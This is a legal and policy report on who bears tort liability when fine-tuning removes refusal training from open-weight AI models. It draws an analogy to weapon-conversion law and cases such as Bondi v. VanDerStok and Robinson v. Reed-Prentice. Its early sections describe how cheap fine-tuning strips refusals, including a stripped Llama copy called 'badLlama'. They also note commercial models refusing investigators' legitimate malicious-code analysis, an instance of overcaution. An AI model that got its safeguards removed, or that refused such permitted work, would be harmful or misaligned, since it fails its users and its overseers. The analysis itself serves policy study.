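# Who is responsible when fine-tuning removes the safeguards from a released AI model

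## How a released model loses its safeguards, and who is involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before release, its developer usually trains it to refuse requests it considers harmful, such as for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Anyone who has the parameters can remove those refusals with further training. When someone is then hurt through the use of an altered copy, several parties have contributed: the developer that trained and released the model, the modifier who changed it, anyone who passed the altered copy on, and the person who used it. Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injury, governs which of them owes the victim compensation, but courts have not yet settled the question.

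Such models are heavily used. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which programmers access many models.

### Why nobody can call the weights back

The parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that determine a model's output for a given input, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open models in 2024. The weights are produced by training rather than chosen by programmers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the process. The weights start more or less at random. A learning algorithm feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to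 make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this across much of the text on the internet until the predictions are reliably good. People still largely cannot interpret the finished weights.

The weights are also portable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an open-weight model the company released that August has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of about 65 gigabytes that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. Training the model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but someone can copy it in the time it takes to download the file.

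With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's machines. Customers use the model through a web page or an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. The company can read the traffic, tighten its safeguards later and shut down accounts. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers. A hospital with confidential records may want exactly that, but it leaves the developer with nothing to observe. OpenAI acknowledges that if attackers fine-tune its released model to get past its refusals, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. Deleting the file from the site that distributed it does little because, as NTIA points out, people who have already downloaded it can share it by other means. One such means is BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator, which Mistral AI used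 to release one of its models.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats irreversibility as a defining feature of open release. It has some authority on this point because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models. A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, whereas it can release a closed model's weights later. It also cannot trace a particular misuse back to a source, and if it fixes a flaw, the corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

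Developers have limited control over a model after release. NTIA expects a model's size to affect how well takedown requests work, because very large models tend to run in commercial data centres. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but they are hard to enforce. Developers can also try to build identifying marks into the weights so that altered copies are traceable, but Tse and colleagues report that such marks are harder to maintain in open models than in closed ones.

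### What refusal training changes

A model trained only on internet text does little except continue text. To make it useful, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of new examples. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, imagine engineers retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals until it writes lyrics in his style.

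Refusal training uses the same tools to change how the model responds to requests. Annotators, human or increasingly AI, write examples of the answers the developer wants, including refusals of dangerous requests, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives such answers without being told to. Alternatively, the developer scores the model's own answers and trains it towards the ones that score well. Either way, the model learns to refuse only after it has learned whatever its original training text contained.

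Refusal training suppresses a capability without deleting it. It changes how the model tends to respond when someone asks about chemistry or computer intrusion, but what the model learned about those subjects is still in the weights.

Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on a very small number of harmful examples. The models then complied with a broad range of dangerous requests, from explosives to malware, although none of the examples dealt with those tasks. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had uncovered behaviour already in the models and added nothing new. This is an inference, but a handful of examples on other subjects could hardly have taught a model to write malware.

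*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of eight chat models. For each model, the researchers built a simple classifier that uses this activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of the same models, many of which had become much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Using the activity at the end of each request, the classifiers still sorted at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with nine in ten harmful requests. The models' internal activity therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests even when the models had largely stopped refusing the harmful ones. The researchers caution that the classifiers detect information a model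 carries, which the model may not use.

A different kind of safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the original training text. OpenAI also did this, filtering out some hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Removing a model's refusals will not bring out knowledge it never learned, though someone modifying the model might still try to teach it that knowledge if they had the right material.

### Three ways the refusals go missing

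In the obvious case, someone deliberately makes a stripped model, a copy of the released model without its refusals, and often succeeds at little expense. Nobel and colleagues mention "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without any of the original safeguards, which plausibly breached Meta's licence.

People can have legitimate reasons for removing a model's safeguards. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face wanted a model's help to investigate. According to Hall, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A security researcher who meets such refusals every day has a legitimate reason to want a model without them.

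Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse an open model into four groups, ranging from ordinary users who don't modify the model to organisations with resources like a developer's. They argue that what passes between these groups matters more than any group alone, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else to download.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. Businesses often fine-tune open models to answer customers' questions or write code in a house style, and this can erode refusals even when the training data are harmless. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless datasets, and 84 of the 138 resulting versions complied with harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points above the original model's. One Llama model originally complied with 0.7% of such requests. After the lighter of two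 kinds of fine-tuning, it complied with between 34% and 59% in nine of fifteen runs, while its rate barely changed in the other six.

The type of data explained much of the difference, but not all of it. Results differed by up to 26 points between runs that used the same model and dataset and varied only in a random setting. On these figures, a firm that customises a model cannot tell from looking at its data whether the refusals have survived, so it would have to test the model. Many such firms will not know they need to test, and a court may treat them very differently from someone who removed the refusals on purpose.

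In both of these cases the modifier holds the weights. Customers can also remove refusals from a closed model through the fine-tuning services that AI companies sell. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes how such a service works. The customer uploads examples and starts a training job, which runs on the company's machines. The experiment that Stanford HAI described succeeded both through OpenAI's service and on weights the researchers held.

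Here, however, the customer has to go through the company. Microsoft screens uploaded data for harmful content, fails the job if it finds too much, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. On OpenAI's forum, a customer complained in a post titled *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* that the company had blocked a training file as unsafe, although its own public screening tool had flagged none of the examples. Such screening will turn away some innocent customers and let some harmful ones through. But the company can check again later and withdraw the altered model. Ramakrishnan regards this as real protection, as long as the company has the staff and systems to monitor what its customers do.

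*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes removing safeguards as far cheaper, and irreversible, once a model's weights are public. The claim about cost looks doubtful, since the experiment Stanford HAI described cost only twenty cents to run through OpenAI's service. Permanence is the sounder distinction. A company that sells fine-tuning can still intervene, and can fairly be asked why it did not, while a developer that has published its weights has no effective way to intervene after release.

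### D, M, H, U and V

This report uses one invented case to test the possible answers. Developer D trains a capable model, gives it the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and publishes the weights for free under a licence that forbids criminal use. Modifier M, a private individual with no connection to D, downloads the model, removes the refusals and uploads the result. Host H distributes M's copy, along with thousands of other models, on its model-sharing website. User U downloads the copy and asks for help attacking a small clinic's computers. D's original model would have refused, but the modified one helps. The clinic's systems go down, and V, a patient, suffers a lasting physical injury because treatment comes too late.

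M and U have never met. H did not remove the model's safeguards and may not have looked at the model. D first learns of this when V's lawyer writes. U has committed a crime and is clearly liable, but may be penniless, abroad or impossible to identify, which is why V's lawyer is writing to the others.

V could suffer the same injury in other circumstances. M may have used a ready-made removal tool, in which case the tool's seller is also involved. Or M may be a firm that customised D's model for its own help desk and shared the result without noticing that it no longer refused harmful requests.

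### What V would have to prove

V's most likely claim is negligence, which Ramakrishnan considers the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. V would have to prove four elements. The defendant must have owed V a duty to take reasonable care, and must have breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The breach must have caused the harm, so V must show that the injury would not have happened without it and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to recognize. Finally, V must have suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional loss, so V's injury in the example is physical. Causation is the hardest element to prove against D, M or H, because U's deliberate crime came between their conduct and V's injury.

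V might instead argue that D's model had a design defect, meaning a flaw in how the product was planned rather than a mistake in making one unit. Many American courts look for a reasonable alternative design, a safer design that was feasible at the time and not unduly costly, and ask whether its omission left the product unreasonably dangerous. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. V would also have to show that the defect caused the injury.

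Product law may not apply to D in the first place, because D gave its model away. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. He also doubts that product law would reach many open releases, because it generally covers things distributed commercially.

V was injured and has four possible defendants. D trained a model to refuse harmful requests, then released it and could not take it back. M removed the refusals but did not hurt anyone directly. H stored a file and served it to anyone who asked. Only U meant to harm the clinic. Which of them should have to compensate V, and if more than one, in what shares?

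## How weapons law treats convertible weapons and conversion parts

Gun law has dealt with a similar chain of people for decades. One company sells an object that cannot fire a bullet, or cannot fire automatically. Another sells a part that makes it able to. Someone converts the object, and the person who shoots it may never have met any of them.

Legislators have regulated weapon conversion in three ways. They can treat a convertible object as the finished weapon, so that its maker and seller carry the legal duties. They can treat a conversion part, meaning a part or kit made to turn a lawful weapon into a restricted one, as a weapon itself. Or they can punish the person who does the conversion. In the clinic example, the maker or seller of the convertible object would correspond to D, the seller of the conversion part to the seller of a removal tool, and the person who converts to M.

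These licensing and criminal laws determine who needs a licence and who can go to prison, while tort law governs V's compensation. Breaking them can still matter in a tort case, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, though a federal statute shields gun makers from many lawsuits. Gun law is useful here mainly because courts have had to decide how easy a conversion must be for the unconverted object to count as dangerous.

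### When a convertible object counts as the weapon

The Gun Control Act of 1968, the main American statute on the gun trade, covers any weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile using an explosive. This explicitly includes starter guns, the pistols that fire blanks at races. The Act also covers a gun's frame or receiver, the main structural part to which the firing components attach.

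The Act's licensing and marking duties fall on businesses. A company that makes, imports or deals in firearms needs a licence, keeps records of its sales and runs background checks on private buyers. Companies that make or import firearms must also mark them with serial numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), people who make guns for their own use do not have to mark them. Someone who finishes a kit at home for their own use may therefore have no duties under these rules, while the company that sold the kit has to comply with all of them.

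The "readily converted" wording can cover a seller who doesn't want anyone to convert anything, because the test is how easily a buyer could do it. The seller's state of mind matters when the government seeks to punish the seller. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained in the Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) that to convict someone of breaking the licensing, record-keeping or serial-number rules, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. For a missed background check, they generally need to prove only that the person knew the facts.

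The National Firearms Act of 1934 is stricter and covers a narrower set of weapons, including machine guns and silencers. The Act defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger, is designed to do so, or can readily be restored to do so. Since 1986, federal law has generally barred private citizens from owning newly made machine guns. These restrictions apply to anyone who has a machine gun, including a collector who bought a disabled but readily restorable military rifle and never touched its mechanism.

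Owners are less likely to be criminally liable if they did not know what their weapon could do. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant's rifle could fire automatically, but he testified that it had never done so while he owned it. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun, but not that he knew the law.

The choice of "restore" over "convert" may also matter, because a gun can be restored only to something it once was, while almost anything might be converted. This could be one reason why an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, which has never been a machine gun, does not count as one merely because it would be easy to convert.

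### A day in a machine shop

Courts have worked out much of what "readily" means in cases about disabled machine guns. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a gun could be readily restored even though the work would have taken about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop.

A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980). It held that the weapons could not be readily restored, because the work required a master gunsmith and about $65,000 worth of tools and equipment.

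In 2006 two appeals courts ruled on M14-type military rifles made by the same company, TRW. The Ninth Circuit held that a restoration taking two hours with ordinary tools met the legal standard. The Sixth Circuit held the same for a restoration taking up to six hours, and noted that the rifle already had all the parts it needed.

The hours of work required do not by themselves explain these rulings. *Smith* and *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* are also hard to reconcile on equipment alone, because ordinary people do not have a properly equipped machine shop. Skill explains the difference better, because a day's routine work by a competent person differs from a job that only a master of the trade can do. Even so, another court could easily have decided *Smith* the other way, and it would be unwise to read it as a general eight-hour rule.

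### The eight factors

The Sixth Circuit also listed factors for deciding whether a weapon can be readily restored. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which administers the federal gun laws, adopted nearly the same list in 2022. Its regulation, 27 CFR 478.11, defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though the process need not be the quickest or easiest. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) lists the regulation's eight factors as time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, parts availability, scope and feasibility.

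Time is how long the process takes. The regulation sets no maximum, and the cases range from minutes to a working day. Ease is how difficult the work is, which isn't quite the same, since a long job may consist of simple steps.

Expertise means the knowledge and skill the work requires. The assessment depends heavily on whom the agency imagines doing the work, because a master gunsmith can quickly finish many jobs that a beginner would never finish. A fair test needs to assume a realistic user, since a skilled examiner's best time could mislead a court. Equipment means the tools required. A weapon that can be converted with a household drill is much more readily convertible than one that needs a workshop few people can use.

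Parts availability covers whether any parts are missing and how easily someone could get them. A complete kit is closer to a gun than one that still needs a scarce part. Expense is the cost of the whole process. The regulation doesn't name a benchmark for it, but the price of getting the same weapon some other way seems a natural one. Few people would spend $65,000 restoring a rifle if they could get a working one for much less.

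Scope is how much the object must be changed. A nearly finished part needs little change, whereas an unformed block of metal needs so much that ATF's rule excludes it. Feasibility concerns whether the process would damage or destroy the object, or cause it to malfunction. Manufacturers can influence feasibility directly by designing an object so that an attempt to convert it ruins it.

The regulation gives none of the eight factors a fixed weight, and ATF may consider others. Under the same 2022 rule, the agency can also look at the tools, templates, instructions and marketing materials that a seller supplies with an unfinished part. Two identical pieces of metal can therefore have different legal status if one comes with a tool for finishing it. This makes some sense, because a seller who includes the tool has reduced the work left for the buyer. It also means that someone who examines only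 the metal can't tell whether the Act applies.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

ATF issued the 2022 rule in response to kits that buyers assemble into working guns at home. Some manufacturers and dealers argued that a kit was not yet a firearm, and sold kits without serial numbers or background checks. The resulting "ghost guns" are nearly impossible to trace. Law-enforcement agencies submitted about 1,600 of them to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

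ATF's new definition of "firearm" included kits that a buyer can readily complete, and its definition of "frame or receiver" included some unfinished ones. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that ATF had exceeded its powers because the Gun Control Act covers no kits, however complete. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in March 2025 by seven votes to two.

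Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found two requirements in the statute. The object must be a "weapon", which the Court took to mean an instrument of combat, and it must be able to fire, be designed to fire, or be readily convertible to fire. The Act therefore does not cover an easily converted object unless it is also a weapon. Industrial tools that drive a projectile with an explosive charge fall outside the Act because they are not instruments of combat.

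The Court worked from one example, a pistol kit that Polymer80 sold as "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every necessary component. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available instructions. Elsewhere in the opinion, Gorsuch put the time at about half an hour.

Gorsuch reasoned that the unassembled kit could be called a weapon because people often use the name of a man-made thing for an unfinished version if its purpose is obvious. A writer may call a draft a novel, and someone may say he bought a table at IKEA when it still needs hours of assembly. Likewise, a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The kit's purpose was equally clear, especially from its name.

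The Court judged whether the Polymer80 kit could be readily converted by comparing it with starter guns. Congress listed starter guns as weapons covered by the Act, even though their makers deliberately block the barrel so that they cannot fire bullets, so they must count as readily convertible. Gorsuch cited *United States v. Mullins*, a 2006 Eighth Circuit case, to show that a person without specialised knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour with a common power tool. The Polymer80 kit needed no more time, effort, expertise or specialised equipment, so it qualified as well.

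Starter gun makers block the barrel to prevent misuse, but Congress still put these guns in the same class as finished firearms. The Gun Control Act covers a gun if an ordinary person can remove its safeguard in an hour.

Using similar reasoning, the Court held that the terms "frame" and "receiver" cover at least some unfinished frames and receivers, including a Polymer80 frame that a novice could finish in minutes. ATF had treated some unfinished frames this way for decades, and the challengers conceded that they did not object to its earlier practice.

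| Object | Court | Work involved | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy Build Shoot" kit | Supreme Court, 2025 | 21 minutes for a first-time user, common tools | Yes |
| Starter gun | Eighth Circuit, 2006 | Less than an hour, no specialised knowledge | Yes |
| M14-type rifle | Ninth Circuit, 2006 | Two hours, ordinary tools | Yes |
| M14-type rifle | Sixth Circuit, 2006 | Up to six hours, all parts present | Yes |
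| Gun in *Smith* | Eighth Circuit, 1973 | About eight hours in an equipped machine shop | Yes |
| Guns in *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* | D.C. trial court, 1980 | A master gunsmith and about $65,000 of equipment | No |

The kit and the starter gun fall under the Gun Control Act's "converted" wording, and the other four rows fall under the National Firearms Act's "restored" wording. A court could reasonably refuse to apply a number from one statute to the other.

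### The line the Court left undrawn

The majority decided very little about harder cases. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, and they did not dispute the government's position that they therefore had to show that the rule itself conflicted with the statute, not just that some applications of it did. The challenge failed because the statute clearly covered at least some kits. Gorsuch wrote that at some point a kit is too incomplete or too hard to assemble to count, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap once enough grains are removed, but he declined to say where that point is. The Court also left open how much weight ATF may give to tools and instructions sold with a part.

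Justice Clarence Thomas thought this approach was too lenient toward the agency. He argued that if a statute defined a motorcycle as a two-wheeled motor vehicle with pedals, a regulation saying the term includes any motor vehicle would be wrong, even though some motor vehicles are motorcycles. He also noted that Congress included "readily be converted" in the clause about weapons but not in the clause about frames and receivers, and he read the omission as deliberate. ATF had taken the same view in a court filing as recently as 2021.

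Thomas also worried about the AR-15, the most popular rifle in America. Owners can cheaply convert it to automatic fire, so if the law treats a receiver as whatever it can readily be converted into, every AR-15 might contain a machine-gun receiver. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit had warned that this logic would turn millions of Americans into "felons-in-waiting". Gorsuch replied that the two statutes use different language and address different problems, and that the government itself did not classify AR-15 receivers as machine-gun receivers.

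Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting separately, objected that the parties had never seriously argued over the demanding standard the majority applied, and suggested that the Court ask them for further briefs. He also suggested that the Act reaches only kits "as close to completion as possible", a reading that Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected in her concurrence.

Thomas's motorcycle example is a fair criticism of how the majority tested the rule, but it does little to show that the Polymer80 kit was not a weapon. The decision is secure for kits that beginners can finish in half an hour, but it offers almost no guidance on kits that take a competent hobbyist a weekend.

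### The rule in 2026

ATF has been reconsidering the rule under the Trump administration. In April, Crump (2026) reported in *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* that the agency had asked a Texas court to pause the *VanDerStok* litigation for 90 days because a rule change was coming. But in May, ATF said in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that its legal review was still under way and that any change would first go out for public comment.

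On 17 August, Texas federal judge Reed O'Connor declared key definitions in ATF's rule unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had overturned his earlier ruling against the rule, but that decision addressed only whether ATF had the authority to adopt it, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). O'Connor found that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms, partly because Americans have a long tradition of making their own guns, and that it was too vague to give people fair notice of what it prohibited.

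The vagueness finding concerns the eight factors. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* quotes O'Connor's view that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition" because the list was open-ended and set no threshold. This complaint could be made about almost any test that lists factors without weighting them, at least where criminal penalties follow. One answer, which Sotomayor had given in *VanDerStok*, is that a manufacturer in doubt can submit its product to ATF for a decision. Kavanaugh agreed that the line was unclear, but expected that the need to prove a knowing violation would protect most people who act in good faith.

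O'Connor's order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and it covers only some of the company's products. It left the regulation's wording in place for everyone else. Enforcement of the older statute has also loosened because the Justice Department let a separate Texas ruling limiting the National Firearms Act take effect, Deese (2026) reported in August in *DOJ letting Texas gun ruling take effect leaves 2A activists hopeful*.

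### When the part counts as the weapon

Legislators might prefer to regulate conversion parts because treating every easily converted rifle, such as the AR-15, as a machine gun would make criminals of millions of owners who have no interest in converting their rifles. Congress instead extended the National Firearms Act's definition of a machine gun to include conversion parts. A part can therefore be a machine gun in law even though it cannot fire anything by itself. On that basis, ATF classified a drop-in part for AR-15-type rifles as a machine gun in 1981.

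Anyone who makes, sells or keeps such a part can be liable, whether or not they own a rifle that it fits. However, a single part counts only if someone designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. A combination of parts counts if someone designed and intended them for conversion, even if not exclusively. A drill doesn't count as a conversion part, even if many people use one to convert rifles. Intent here refers to the purpose behind the part. Under *Staples*, a prosecutor must also show that the person charged knew what the part was.

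This arrangement does not hold the maker of the host weapon responsible, and not everyone accepts that. California's AB 1127 and the lawsuits against Glock both target the maker of a pistol that others convert.

### When the law punishes the converter

Under American law, whether converting a gun is a crime depends on the weapon that results. Making a machine gun without federal approval is a crime, and private citizens have had almost no way to get that approval since 1986. The maker commits the crime by completing the work, even if they never intend to hurt anyone. Making an ordinary gun at home for personal use, however, is generally legal under federal law.

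British law deals more directly with the person who converts a weapon. The Firearms Act 1968 makes it an offence for anyone except a registered dealer to convert an imitation firearm into a real one. In 2017 Parliament also made it an offence to possess an article that could help with such a conversion while intending to use it that way. This can cover the household drill that the American definition leaves out, but prosecutors have to prove that its owner intended to use it for a conversion. A seller who supplies the same drill without that intention commits no offence under this provision.

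Such offences blame the person who chose to do the work, so they are of little use when nobody can find that person. In *VanDerStok*, the government told the Supreme Court that its attempts to trace ghost guns to their owners had been "almost entirely futile", which helps explain why ATF targeted the companies selling kits.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain also regulates convertible objects, with a shorter test than the American one. The Firearms Act 1982 applies to an imitation that looks like a firearm and is "readily convertible" into one. An imitation is readily convertible if someone without special skill in making or adapting guns could convert it using only tools that people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes.

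The British test does not consider time or cost. A conversion that takes an amateur a weekend with household tools would meet it, but a ten-minute job on a specialised machine would not. Under the American factors, either conversion might or might not qualify. The British test is more predictable, though it covers more conversions as better tools become common in homes.

An imitation that meets the test is subject to the controls on real firearms, so ordinary owners as well as traders must comply. An accused person has a defence if he shows that he did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the imitation was readily convertible. He bears the burden of proof, unlike in *Staples*, where the government had to prove knowledge.

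Owners can get into legal trouble without modifying their weapons. In February 2025, British police held an amnesty for certain blank-firing pistols from four Turkish brands, which adults had been able to buy without a licence. Tests had found the pistols readily convertible, and people who had bought one in good faith now took a serious legal risk by keeping it.

The European Union puts more of the burden of preventing conversion on the designer. Its firearms directive treats an object as a firearm if it looks like one and its construction or material allows conversion. In 2019 the European Commission added technical standards for alarm and signal weapons, which fire blanks, irritants or flares. These weapons must be designed so that nobody can convert them with ordinary tools. Their main components must not work in a real firearm, and nobody should be able to remove or modify the barrel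 without destroying the whole device.

A manufacturer can sell a device that meets these standards outside the controls on firearms, and national authorities have to check that it meets them. A device that fails the standards counts as a firearm even if no buyer has tried to convert it.

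## The view that the modifier should answer

One view is that V's lawyer should pursue M and leave D alone. D released a model that would have refused U's request, and M chose to change it. People who defend this view usually start from the principle that whoever controlled a decision should answer for it, and D had no control over M's decision.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website-building software Drupal, makes this argument in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people make many of the decisions about it. One team may fine-tune the model, a website may distribute it, and a business may connect it to its own data and tools. Buytaert compares this with Drupal, whose code anyone can copy and change. He holds the owner of a fraudulent Drupal website responsible for it, because the owner controls what the site does. The Drupal project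 is responsible for what it controls, such as keeping a reported security flaw private until a fix is ready.

In the clinic example, M had complete control over the change. M could have left the refusals in place, or removed them for private use and never uploaded the modified model. D could not make either choice for M and did not know M existed.

This doesn't clear D of everything, and Buytaert doesn't claim it does. He would make developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. One of his examples is a bar, which in many American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar didn't control the customer's driving, but it did control the last drink, just as D controlled the release. Buytaert accepts that, for a model that made catastrophic harm much easier, release could be the last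 moment when anyone had meaningful control. An attack on one small clinic is far below what he means by catastrophic, but the same reasoning applies. M's control gives V a good reason to sue M, but it can't show that D took enough care before publishing.

Defenders add that most modification is lawful and useful. Businesses adapt open models to their own work, and Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would analyse malicious code. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to countries that cannot train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can download a smaller model and adapt it to local needs. If D had to pay for whatever people did with altered copies, it might stop publishing models, and these users would lose out because of what M did.

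Gomes also warns that restricting access without a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker. The evidence is indirect and includes the smuggling of restricted AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what happens when developers stop releasing weights or face lawsuits for releasing them.

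When someone removes a model's safeguards, Gomes would place product liability on whoever deploys the modified model, citing the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. But Gomes concedes that liability gives incentives to commercial actors and does little about non-commercial misuse. M uploaded the model for free, and may have no money to pay V even if held liable.

### The industry letter of July 2026

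Nvidia's letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the best-known recent defence of open release. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed the first version on 24 July. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering limits on American companies' use of models like it.

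The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that openness improves security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outside researchers can find and fix flaws. It admits that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but rejects prohibition as the response.

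The admission helps D, who could not have supervised M. It helps V less, because a rule that makes the modifier pay works only if someone can find the modifier. The letter doesn't say who should compensate people like V. It is about whether governments should prohibit open release, and someone could agree with all of it and still think that D should pay for a careless release.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the leading American developers of closed models, were missing from the letter's first list of signatories. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban, and that barring American businesses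 from using open models would do nothing about misuse because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unpersuaded and noted that Anthropic has released no open-weight models. The letter's backers have interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

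Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim about security. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That would give D a duty before release, and M could still be responsible for what happens afterwards.

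### A hole in the safety gate

The most useful precedent for D is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1980. Reed-Prentice made a machine that moulded plastic between two plates, one of which moved. A metal gate with a Plexiglas window kept the operator's hands away from the plates, and the machine would not run while the gate was open. The gate complied with the state's safety code.

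Plastic Jewel Parts bought one of these machines in 1965 to mould beads onto a nylon cord. The cord had to pass through in a continuous line, which the closed gate blocked, so Plastic Jewel cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. The machine could then run with an opening big enough for a hand. In October 1971 Gerald Robinson, who was 17 and had worked there for about three weeks, somehow got his hand through the hole during a cycle, and the machine seriously injured him.

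Reed-Prentice had known about the practice. Before the sale, its representatives visited the factory and saw earlier machines with the same hole. Plastic Jewel's manager asked whether a gate could be designed to suit the work. Reed-Prentice sent a letter complaining that its customer had defeated the safeguards and refusing to change the design.

The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed six to one and dismissed the case. Chief Judge Cooke wrote that a maker's responsibility depends on the product's condition when it leaves the maker's hands, and this machine had been safe then. He accepted that makers must allow for some unintended uses. For example, a screwdriver maker should expect people to open cans with the tool and must make the shank strong enough. But he held that foreseeability does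 not matter when someone deliberately defeats a built-in safety feature. A maker need not design a product "that is impossible to abuse", or follow it down the chain of distribution to see what buyers do to it.

Workers' compensation law generally prevents employees from suing their employers, so the ruling could leave someone in Robinson's position with no tort claim. Cooke recognised this but did not think it justified moving the loss to the manufacturer.

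Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, thought the jury was entitled to find Reed-Prentice negligent. The machine could not make Plastic Jewel's product unless someone cut the gate, and Reed-Prentice knew it. An expert had described two modifications that would have made the work safe, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. Fuchsberg agreed that nobody has to build a machine that is impossible to abuse, but he thought a company could still be liable for ignoring a misuse it had seen and could have prevented for less than 2% of the price.

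D is in some ways better placed than Reed-Prentice. It never met M, and M did not need to strip the model to do ordinary work with it. A court that excused Reed-Prentice could excuse D fairly easily. But Cooke's reasoning depended on the gate being a sound safeguard that would have made the accident impossible if Plastic Jewel had left it alone. V would reply that the model's refusals were never a sound safeguard, because someone could remove them for twenty cents. The New York Court of Appeals has itself limited *Robinson*, first where a guard was sold as removable, and later where a discarded shield may have been defective from the start.

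*Robinson* also fits the deliberate modifier much better than the accidental one. Cooke was writing about someone who consciously bypasses a safety feature. A firm that customises D's model for its help desk is doing what open-weight developers invite customers to do. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning often weakened refusals. That looks more like opening a can with a screwdriver, a use the manufacturer should expect. If D knew of the problem and gave no warning, the firm could fairly argue that D should share the blame.

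### When a later act breaks the chain

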